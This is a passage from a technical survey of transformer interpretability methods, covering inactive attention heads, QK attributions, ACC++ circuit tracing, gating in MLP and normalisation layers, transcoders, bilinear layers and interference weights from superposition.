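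Attention to the first token is an unreliable sign that a head is inactive. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 criteria for inactivity in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Some criteria use the attention pattern, some the size of the value vectors and some the size of the head's output. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, they zeroed the heads that a criterion marked as inactive and recorded the model's answer. They selected the heads separately for each question, so a head could be zeroed on one and left unchanged on the next.

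On average, they could zero 12.2% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could zero only 4.6%. The comparison slightly favours the 12.2% figure because it uses whichever of the other 11 criteria worked best for each model. But one of those criteria, the average size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer, came first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. In three models, attention to the first token did slightly better than all the alternatives.

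The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 models. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, first-token attention identified 1.5% of heads as removable, while the best alternative identified 19.5%. On MMLU, a head in this model ranked in the top 15% for first-token attention with only 7.7% of its attention on the first token, so most heads gave that token little attention. On PIQA, another benchmark, the same rank required 26.5%. A head can also produce a tiny output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors, which a criterion based on one sink misses.

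Multiple-choice accuracy is a rather coarse test of whether the model uses a head. A head would look inactive if it shifted the probabilities without changing the chosen answer, or if it mattered only for writing longer text. The 12% figure measures how many heads the models could do without on these questions, but it doesn't show that those heads read nothing.

### What frozen attention patterns hide

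Attention depends on context, so it is hard to trace. Changing one token can change both where a head attends and what it copies. Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing the recorded attention patterns, as in their V-composition test. With the shares *A*_ij fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the tokens' vectors. In a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the final output is then exactly the sum of contributions from separate paths, each path having a fixed strength for that text.

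This shows how much each token contributed through each path, given where the heads attended, but not why they attended there. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe what went wrong when their team at Anthropic drew attribution graphs with attention patterns frozen. These graphs show how features influence each other on one prompt.

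In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the heads attended to that word. In the real model, the final "Aunt" helps determine where they attend, but in the frozen model, one could replace it with any other word and the same heads would still copy "Sally" with the same strength.

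The second example was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B, and the graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the question, but it did not show how the model picked the right option. In both cases the graph correctly shows which information reached the output, but not the computation in the QK circuits that selected it.

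### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with *QK attributions*, which explain a head's score for one pair of tokens. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a small number of features, plus an error. Suppose the current token's vector is a sum of feature directions *d*_a with strengths *f*_a, and the other token's vector is a sum of directions *d*_b with strengths *g*_b. Multiplying out the score gives

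*s*_ij = Σ_a Σ_b *f*_a *g*_b (*d*_aᵀ W_QK *d*_b) + terms for biases and errors

Once the features are fixed, the number in brackets is the same for every text, while the strengths depend on the text. If the number in brackets is 0.5 and the two strengths are 4 and 3, the pair adds 6 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing, however large the number in brackets is.

The researchers also compute *head loadings* to find out which heads matter for a connection between two features. A head's loading is the product of the two features' strengths, the head's OV weight between them, and its attention share from one token to the other. They compute loadings one layer at a time because the number of routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Working this way means they have to approximate what happens in the MLP layers, which they could treat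 as linear in their earlier graphs.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" responded to it both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" only where it entered the QK circuits of the chosen heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. Freezing the attention of the other heads cut the number needed by more than half.

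An earlier group of heads had moved the information about "Aunt" onto "Sally", as the previous-token head does in the two-layer model. In Haiku, first-name features on "Sally" matched features on "Aunt" for titles that precede names. Position may also matter, but Kamath and colleagues did not examine it.

An attention score often combines several independent matches. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", a feature for "Mary" on the current token matched a feature on "Sue" for tokens that follow "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" on one side and the aunt-or-uncle feature on the other, contributed little to the score.

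In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. A constant term on the query side gave the heads some tendency to attend to correct answers in any text, and features for the multiple-choice format strengthened that tendency. Steering supported this account, since the model's answer changed when the researchers suppressed the feature on B and injected it into A or C. They could not determine how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because tracing them back led to the autoencoders' reconstruction errors.

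Context can determine which attention heads carry information from a word. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depended on rather similar features at the word "banana", but different heads carried them. Banana and yellow features together raised the attention scores of one group, the concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. With red, the effects were reversed. The concordance heads turned what they copied into a signal that the statement was plausible, while the discordance heads produced a signal that it was discordant.

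Replacing a yellow feature with a red one on the query side of these heads moved their attention and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. The weights give some indication of each head's role, since the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. But both groups are present in every run, and the words in the question determine which group sends its signal.

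QK attributions explain a token's attention score, but the share of attention it receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. A feature pair that adds 5 to every token's score will rank high in each token's list of attributions but has no effect on the attention pattern. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore also have to explain why it ignored the others. The attributions for those tokens are available, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the important ones. Their results are case studies on individual prompts, and they expect the heads to have other roles on other text.

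### Which signals caused the attention

ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deals directly with the competition. It extends *attention-causal communication* (ACC), a method for finding the signals that caused a head to attend from one token to another. ACC++ uses the model's own components and doesn't need sparse autoencoders.

ACC++ begins with one head and one pair of tokens, the current token and a token it attends to. It splits the stream vector at the current token into the outputs of the earlier components that wrote to it, then takes the part of each output that lies along each singular direction of W_QK. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For every candidate, ACC++ calculates the contribution to the scores of all the tokens the head could attend to, and estimates the effect on the attended token's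 share of attention. It removes the candidates one by one, starting with the largest estimated effect and recalculating the share each time, until the share falls below a threshold, and counts the removed candidates as signals.

A parallel procedure finds signals on the side of the token that the head attends to. Repeating both procedures for the heads that wrote the signals produces a circuit for a single prompt. The trace needs only one run of the model. The method also works for models that rotate queries and keys according to token position, because ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors and keeps a single W_QK for each head.

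The earlier version of ACC used a linear approximation to softmax and chose components and directions separately. ACC++ changed both, which cut the average circuit on IOI prompts from 7,086 connections to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. The smaller circuits still account for the attention by the method's own test, so many of the connections in the old ones were unnecessary. Because ACC++ made both changes at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of handling softmax properly.

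The circuits also differ between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 small, they fall cleanly into two groups according to whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause. Mover head 9.9 copies the correct name in both groups, but the combined signals it receives at the final token point in partly opposite directions. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal onto "Kelly" that was automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" by matching this signal. When the correct name comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

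The circuits depend on different features of the prompt in different models. In Pythia-160M, they group more by the prompt's wording than by the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they group first by name order and then by language, so the same heads exchange partly different signals in English and French. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but with only four languages, this is weak evidence.

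The threshold for deciding when a head has stopped attending is a rule of thumb. One language model writes the labels, and another judges whether they fit. A statistical test on these judgements found meaningful labels for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A signal that causes a head to attend somewhere may not affect the answer, although removing groups of signals often changed performance on IOI. When a signal comes from an MLP layer, ACC++ identifies the layer but doesn't trace what caused the layer to write the signal.

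## How nonlinear units and normalisation gate information

Tracing an attention head's signals backwards often leads to an MLP layer. These layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues mostly left them out of their analysis and called this a major weakness. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function between its input and output matrices, so the product of the two matrices doesn't describe what the layer does.

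Leaving out a constant output term, the layer computes

MLP(*x*) = W_out *s*(W_in *x* + *b*)

Here *b* holds each neuron's bias, a stored constant. W_in *x* + *b* gives each neuron's pre-activation, and the nonlinear function *s* turns this into the activation that scales the neuron's column of W_out.

The stream is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so a pre-activation is also a sum, with one term for each earlier component. *Every Component Is a Lookup* uses this to trace credit through MLP layers. The weights determine how much a given output from an earlier component adds to the sum, but the effect on the neuron's activation depends on where the rest of the sum falls on the curve of *s*.

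If *x* changes by a small amount *δ*, the layer's output changes by approximately

W_out diag(*s*′(W_in *x* + *b*)) W_in *δ*

Here *s*′ is the slope of *s*, and diag places the neurons' slopes on the diagonal of a matrix that is zero everywhere else. Only this middle matrix depends on the input. With ReLU, each slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so an input that turns a neuron off in effect deletes it from both weight matrices. The plain product W_out W_in would be correct only if every neuron were on. *TensorLens* (2026) takes a related approach, rewriting a whole transformer, including its activation functions and normalisation, as one linear operator that depends on the input.

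### A neuron that needs two inputs

Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2*f* + 4*c* − 5), where the features *f* and *c* are each either 0 or 1.

| *f* | *c* | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight on *f* is always 2, but *f* changes the output only when *c* is 1. If *f* and *c* never occur together, the neuron never fires, so neither feature affects its output, even though *c* has the larger weight. The weights, the bias and the two features' possible values are enough to work out that the neuron fires only when both features are present. But whether both ever occur in the same place depends on the inputs and the earlier layers, and can't be determined from the neuron's own weights.

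Whether *f* changes the output depends on the neuron's bias as well as its weights. If the bias were −1 instead of −5, *f* would change the output whether or not *c* was present. A virtual weight or composition score leaves out the bias, so it would be the same with either bias.

This neuron also shows where the local linear map goes wrong. When *f* is 0 and *c* is 1, the slope is zero, so the map predicts that *f* has no effect, yet switching *f* on raises the output from 0 to 1. When both are 1, the map predicts that removing *f* will lower the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1. Because slopes describe only small changes, trying the feature's other values across its normal range is a safer way to find out whether a neuron reads it.

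### Leaks and gates

Many transformers use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies the pre-activation *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, which gives a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero for negative *z*. If the example uses GELU, switching *f* on when *c* is 1 raises the output from −0.159 to 0.841, a change of 1, as before. When *c* is 0, switching *f* on lowers the output from almost exactly zero to −0.004.

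So the neuron now reads *f* in both contexts, but in one of them about 250 times more weakly and with the opposite sign. One such leak is negligible for most purposes, but a layer has thousands of neurons, and only measurement can show whether their leaks add up to a significant effect. With GELU, "not read" has to mean "read too weakly to matter", which requires choosing a threshold.

Gated units go further. They remain the default in deployed language models, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey. A gated layer has two input matrices, W and V, and computes

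P((W*x*) ⊙ *σ*(V*x*))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and P is the output matrix. In the common version, SwiGLU, *σ* is the Swish function, *z*/(1 + e^−*z*).

For a single unit, let *p* be the number that comes from W and *g* the number that comes from V. The unit's output is *p* × Swish(*g*). Raising *p* by 1 changes the output by 2.86 if *g* is 3, by 0 if *g* is 0, and by −0.14 if *g* is −3. Similarly, *g* has no effect when *p* is 0, and a rise in *g* that would increase the output for positive *p* decreases it for negative *p*. Even the sign of a weight therefore doesn't determine whether a feature raises or lowers a gated unit's output.

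### Silent neurons can still read

A neuron's output can depend on a feature even when its activation and slope are both zero. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*f* − 3*h*), where *f* and the inhibitory feature *h* are each 0 or 1. When both are present, the pre-activation is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. Without *h*, it would output 2, so the output depends on *h*. It doesn't depend on *f* for this input, because *h* keeps it at 0 whether or not *f* is present. When *f* is absent, the neuron outputs 0 with or without *h*.

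A neuron's activation is zero both when nothing excites it and when something suppresses it. Methods that examine only active units miss the second case. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from attribution graphs, which by default show only the features active on a prompt. When a question is about somebody the model knows, other features suppress the model's "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers requires explaining why those features are off, but the graph leaves them out.

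Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on at least one prompt of a pair. That works when a researcher already has a contrast in mind. But any prompt leaves tens of millions of features inactive, and they had no established way to search these without a hypothesis. They suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on. Scores that weight a connection by how often its two features are active together would also miss this kind of inhibition.

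*Every Component Is a Lookup* scores an earlier component by the length of the vector it adds to a layer's pre-activations, which counts suppression because negative amounts add as much to the length as positive ones. These scores predicted components' effects in knockout experiments. But they include an inhibitory contribution whether or not the neuron would otherwise have fired. In the example, *h* would get the same credit whether or not *f* was present.

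### Normalisation

Normalisation comes in two common forms. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries, which is ‖*x*‖/√*d* for a vector with *d* entries. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) points out that researchers can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights.

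With RMSNorm, a component *u* of the *d*-dimensional stream vector *x* reaches the layer as *u*√*d*/‖*x*‖. The factor √*d*/‖*x*‖ is the same for every component, and *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes it as one shared scale on all the contributions to a model's output. If ‖*x*‖ grows tenfold for any reason, a component of fixed size therefore reaches the layer at a tenth of its previous strength.

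This can turn a neuron off. In the earlier example, suppose *f* and *c* add 2 and 4 to the pre-activation when the stream has its usual length, which leaves 1 after the bias. If the stream becomes 25% longer, the two features add only 4.8 in total, the pre-activation falls to −0.2, and the neuron turns off. Adding a component at right angles to the rest of the stream and three-quarters as long would lengthen the stream this much, even if the neuron's weights don't respond to that component's direction. Normalisation is thus an exception to the rule that a part of the network reads only what its weights respond to, although it transmits only the change in length this way.

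The stream also tends to lengthen with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this growth, in which each of *L* layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. The squared length of the sum is then *L* on average, so its length is about √*L*. After 100 layers, each contribution reaches the next layer at about a tenth of the strength it would have had alone, and a later layer has to add a vector about ten units long to overwrite the accumulated sum.

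In real models, the stream can grow faster than this. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that its length grows exponentially over the layers in several models. The norms of the matrices that write to the stream grow at a similar rate, while the norms of those that read from it stay roughly constant. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions relative to the stream were steady in the first half of the model and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. A virtual weight does not reflect these changes in scale, so the same value can stand for a strong link between neighbouring layers or a weak one between layers with many others writing in between.

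The length of the residual stream vector also varies between tokens at the same layer. A decoder with access to the raw stream could recover this length, but a layer behind a normalisation step receives the same input whether the vector is *x* or 2*x*. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that a layer can therefore match the scale of its output to the stream's length only on average, so its output is too large for some tokens and too small for others.

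Baroni (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model, and the largest model's prediction error rose by only 0.03. Direct logit attribution, which credits each component with its direct contribution to the next-token scores, became exact in the modified models. Attribution patching, which estimates an intervention's effect from gradients, did not become significantly more accurate, so other nonlinearities probably cause most of its error. GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which adjust how certain a prediction is, were inactive in the modified models, as one would expect if they work by changing the length of the residual stream vector.

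### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders can make the activations before and after an MLP layer easier to interpret, but they don't simplify the layer itself. One feature in its output typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher can estimate how much an input feature contributes to an output feature by multiplying the input feature's strength by a slope, but the slope changes with the text.

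*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the problem. An intervention on one text might show that this feature helps to activate a later feature, but it would not show whether English surnames could do the same, or whether Polish surnames sometimes occur without this effect.

Their solution is to replace the layer with a *transcoder*, a wider network trained to produce the same output from the same input:

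TC(*x*) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc *x* + b_enc) + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's, plus a penalty on the features' activations that keeps most of them at zero. The transcoders had 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream, or 24,576 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each feature has an encoder vector *e* (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector *d* (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output.

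On a given token, feature *i* adds to the pre-activation of a feature *j* in a later layer the amount

*z*_i × (*d*_i · *e*_j)

As in a QK attribution, the activation *z*_i depends on the text, while the product in brackets depends only on weights, in this case the transcoders' weights. For connections through an attention head, this fixed product also includes the head's OV matrix, and the attention share multiplies the result.

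The factorisation doesn't remove the gating. Its derivation assumes that feature *j* is active, so the ReLU can be ignored. If the neuron with inputs *f* and *c* were a transcoder feature, the formula would assign *f* a contribution of 2 whenever *f* was present, even when *c* was absent and the feature was inactive. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat attention shares as fixed and replace normalisation with a scaling constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after the step. The fixed weight therefore describes what one feature adds to another's sum, but finding out whether that addition matters still requires running the model.

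The fixed part is still informative. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens directly excite the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could work out what a feature responds to using activations from real prompts, but without seeing the words. One feature in layer 8 received contributions from a semicolon feature at the current token, a year feature one token back, a surname feature two tokens back and an opening-bracket feature six tokens back. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They used the activations to find which features mattered on the prompt, and the fixed weights to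 help identify what those features were.

They also examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had traced much of this behaviour to MLP layer 10. The transcoder features in that layer that varied most across 100 such prompts had strong fixed connections from features for two-digit numbers, through an attention head in layer 9. When fewer than 24 units were kept, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the layer's own neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which boosted all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

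### What the replacement leaves out

A transcoder's fixed weights describe the original model only as far as the transcoder approximates it accurately. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. This suggests that transcoder features are no harder to understand than sparse autoencoder features, but the comparison didn't test whether they work the way the original layer does.

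*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a term W_skip *x* to the earlier transcoder design and reports a better approximation with no loss in interpretability scores. This term is a linear path around the features, with no threshold. The paper also uses TopK, which keeps only the features with the highest pre-activations, so a feature can drop out because others became stronger, much as a token's attention weight under softmax can fall because other tokens' scores rose.

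Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. Each connection in their graphs is again an activation multiplied by a weight, with attention patterns and normalisation denominators frozen at their values for the prompt. When their largest transcoder replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. To study one prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so they also perturbed features and compared the effects with the replacement model's predictions. The predictions were reasonably accurate for effects a few layers later and much less accurate for effects many layers later.

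*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets a single limit on active features across layers, so some layers can use more features than others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are single MLP neurons "in disguise". For those features, the replacement may be quite close to the original mechanism, but it simplifies less than it appears to. The same paper points out that two openly available cross-layer transcoders read the residual stream before normalisation, whereas MLP neurons respond to directions in the normalised vector. The transcoders' encoders must therefore imitate normalisation as well as the neurons.

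### Removing the nonlinear function

Another option is to build the model so that its MLP layers are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use gated layers without the function *σ*. Unit *a* then computes (*w*_a · *x*)(*v*_a · *x*), the product of two weighted sums. Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of inputs:

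Σ_i Σ_j *b*_aij *x*_i *x*_j

The numbers *b*_aij form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices instead of a matrix's two. Together they describe the layer completely and are the same for every input.

But each number in the tensor multiplies two inputs, so it has no effect unless both are nonzero. If the features *f* and *c* interact only with each other, and the combined coefficient for the pair is 1, the output is *fc*. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(2*f* + 4*c* − 5) computes the same function. The dependence on *c* is explicit in the tensor, whereas in the ReLU neuron it is implicit in the threshold. If *f* and *c* never occur together, the connection still has no effect. Pearce and colleagues note that, for sparse features in general, only interactions between active features contribute.

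The tensor can be used to find which inputs drive a chosen output. Fixing an output direction turns the tensor into a symmetric matrix Q, and the output becomes *x*ᵀQ*x*. Splitting Q into eigenvectors *q*_i with eigenvalues *λ*_i gives Σ_i *λ*_i(*q*_i · *x*)², a sum of terms that don't interact.

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small classifiers of handwritten digits. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its top stroke and its lower part, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved nearly all of the accuracy. They also used the weights to construct patterns that make the model misclassify digits, without running the model on any images. One such pattern changed only pixels near the edge, which the weights showed the model could use even though they were active in fewer than 1% of images.

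In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues examined an output feature that responds to negations such as "not" and promotes positive words. The weights showed strong interactions between negation features and negative-sentiment features, but hardly any interaction of either kind with itself. So the output feature needs both, as in "not bad". The matrix Q had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two signals produces such a pair, because *mn* equals (*m* + *n*)²/4 − (*m* − *n*)²/4. With only one signal present, the two squares cancel. The activation predicted from these two eigenvectors correlated with the feature's actual activation at 0.66, rising to 0.76 for large values when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but two eigenvectors also gave correlations above 0.75 for most features in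 three language models.

These analyses used more than the weights. In the language models, the input and output features came from sparse autoencoders trained on activations. The autoencoders also affected how simple the weights looked. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

In a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, the bilinear version performed only slightly worse than SwiGLU, reaching a loss of 1.337 compared with 1.321 after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the gap shrank to 1.337 against 1.336, because the bilinear layers ran faster. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) finds the gap large enough in some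 settings to justify a new activation function, and reports that this function performs about as well as SwiGLU while preserving the useful structure of the weights.

Existing models are a bigger obstacle. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that a layer with a nonlinear activation has no such tensor and that obtaining a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues did convert TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually flattening its Swish activation into a straight line during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, and the gap was still closing. However, the converted model has new weights, so its tensor doesn't explain the original model.

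Replacing the MLP layers still leaves softmax attention in place. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) combines bilinear layers with a bilinear form of attention, so that one tensor can describe a whole transformer, and reports that such models perform comparably to standard ones. For a deep network, the full tensor is too large to write out, so the method works with the smaller tensors of the individual layers. Depth also increases the number of input combinations that matter. Two stacked bilinear layers produce products of up to four inputs, each of which has an effect only when all its factors are nonzero.

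## How superposition creates connections that carry no function

Transcoders and bilinear layers let researchers describe an MLP layer in terms of features instead of neurons. But the features still interact through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. As a result, almost every earlier feature has a nonzero virtual weight to almost every later one, whether or not the connection is useful. An *interference weight* is a virtual weight that exists because features share dimensions and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

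### Thousands of features in a few hundred dimensions

Suppose 4,096 features write to a 256-dimensional stream, and 4,096 features in a later layer read from it. Each of the roughly 16.8 million pairs of earlier and later features has a virtual weight, which is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The weight is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular, and 256 dimensions allow at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions.

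If the vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, the typical size of an inner product is 1/√256, or about 0.06. Among 16.8 million inner products, a few are much larger by chance, and the largest is about 0.33, more than five times the typical size.

Choosing the directions carefully can redistribute the overlap but can't remove it. Suppose each earlier feature should have a weight of 1 to one partner in the later layer and 0 to everything else. If the partners are listed in the same order, the ideal table of weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The actual table is a product of two matrices whose shared dimension is 256, so its rank is at most 256. If a matrix has rank *r* and its diagonal sums to *n*, its squared entries add up to at least *n*²/*r*. With *n* = 4,096 and *r* = 256, that is 65,536. The diagonal accounts for 4,096 of this total, and the rest has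 to come from weights that should be zero. Their root mean square is therefore at least 0.0605, only slightly below the 0.0625 that random directions give.

### Why training tolerates the overlap

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The output is ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*), where each column of W is the direction of one feature. Overlap between these directions does little harm if features are rarely active, because two overlapping features are then rarely active together. A negative bias also lets the ReLU set small outputs caused by overlap to zero.

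One arrangement they found has five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and has a weight of 1.45 to its own output, 0.45 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −1.17 to the other two, with a bias of −0.45 on every output. If only feature 1 is active, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two outputs are negative before the ReLU, which sets them to 0. As long as at most one feature is active at a time, you could delete all 20 weights between different features without changing any output.

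The outputs are wrong if features 1 and 3 are active together. Each gets 1.45 − 1.17 − 0.45 = −0.17, so both outputs are 0. Feature 2, which lies between them and is not active, gets 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45. But if this combination almost never occurs in the data, the mistake adds almost nothing to the average error, and storing five features instead of two is worth it.

### From overlapping features to overlapping weights

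In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah extended this idea from features to the weights between them. Suppose the features of one layer have directions *v*_j and those of the next have directions *u*_i. Let *a*_ij be the "ideal weight" from feature *j* to feature *i*, the one the network would use if features didn't have to share dimensions. To put these ideal weights into the smaller space, the network needs roughly the matrix

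M = Σ_ij *a*_ij *u*_i *v*_jᵀ

If the directions have length 1, the virtual weight from feature *l* to feature *k* is then

*u*_kᵀ M *v*_l = *a*_kl + Σ_(i,j)≠(k,l) *a*_ij (*u*_k · *u*_i)(*v*_j · *v*_l)

The first term is the ideal weight. The second sums the interference from every other connection, each contributing in proportion to the overlap between the two connections' targets times the overlap between their sources. Olah calls this *weight superposition*.

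With random directions in 256 dimensions, a single leak is usually about 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.004. If 4,096 features each connect to one of 4,096 others with an ideal weight of 1, the leaks add up to about 0.26 for a typical pair and to more than 1 for the most extreme of the 16.8 million pairs. Some unconnected pairs would therefore have a larger virtual weight than a typical connected pair. Training can find better directions than random ones, so these figures are only a rough guide to real models.

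The formula is also only approximate. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider a network that has to double two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. The formula adds a weight of 2 for each feature, which makes 4, but one weight of 2 doubles both. They suspect that weights sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. If so, methods from compressed sensing, which recover sparse signals from a few linear measurements, might not be able to recover the ideal weights.

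### What one feature connects to

Ameisen and colleagues ran into interference when they tried to describe how features interact in general, instead of on one prompt at a time. A feature in their cross-layer transcoders has a separate decoder vector for each MLP output it writes to. For a feature *s* in layer ℓ_s and a later feature *t* in layer ℓ_t, they define the virtual weight as

V_st = (Σ_ℓ *d*_s,ℓ) · *e*_t

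where *d*_s,ℓ is the vector that *s* writes at layer ℓ, *e*_t is the encoder vector of *t*, and the sum runs from layer ℓ_s up to the layer just before ℓ_t. The sum covers everything that *s* has written by the time *t* reads the stream, but only along the direct route.

Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest positive and negative virtual weights of a feature in their 18-layer model that they labelled "Say a game name". Some made sense, including those that linked it to another "Say a game name" feature and to one for Ultimate frisbee. Many others linked it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

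Connections that look odd to a person might still be useful to the model, so they also checked whether the model had any occasion to use them. They sampled 1,000 features, spread evenly across the layers, from those that mattered on addition prompts, and computed all the virtual weights into and out of them. They then ran the model on about 150 million tokens and recorded which pairs of features were ever active together. The smallest weights mostly joined pairs that never were. More surprisingly, so did a significant proportion of the extremely large positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. (Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, attribute this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original appendix names the 18-layer model.)

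A positive weight has no effect if its target is off whenever its source is on. The loss doesn't depend on such a weight, so training doesn't push it towards zero. Negative weights are harder to judge, because a strong one may be what keeps the target off.

Ameisen and colleagues call their result suggestive rather than conclusive, since even 150 million tokens could miss the rare texts where a connection matters. An unusual input could also activate features that normally never occur together. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, so it isn't clear that safety research can ignore these weights.

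### A network whose real connections are known

Nobody knows which connections ought to exist in a language model, so Olah and colleagues returned to the 2022 toy model, where the answer is known. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*) as a way to store features, but it can also be treated as the simplest possible circuit, in which each input feature should activate only the output feature with the same index. The ideal weights would then form an identity matrix, while the actual virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW.

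The experiment used 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time, so about two were active at once. The circuit needs a weight matrix U with 1s on the diagonal and 0s in the other 9,900 entries, but U has rank at most 20. With that rank, if all 100 diagonal weights equal 1, the other weights must have a root mean square of at least 0.2. Training was stopped early because an undertrained network looked more like the language model it was to be compared with.

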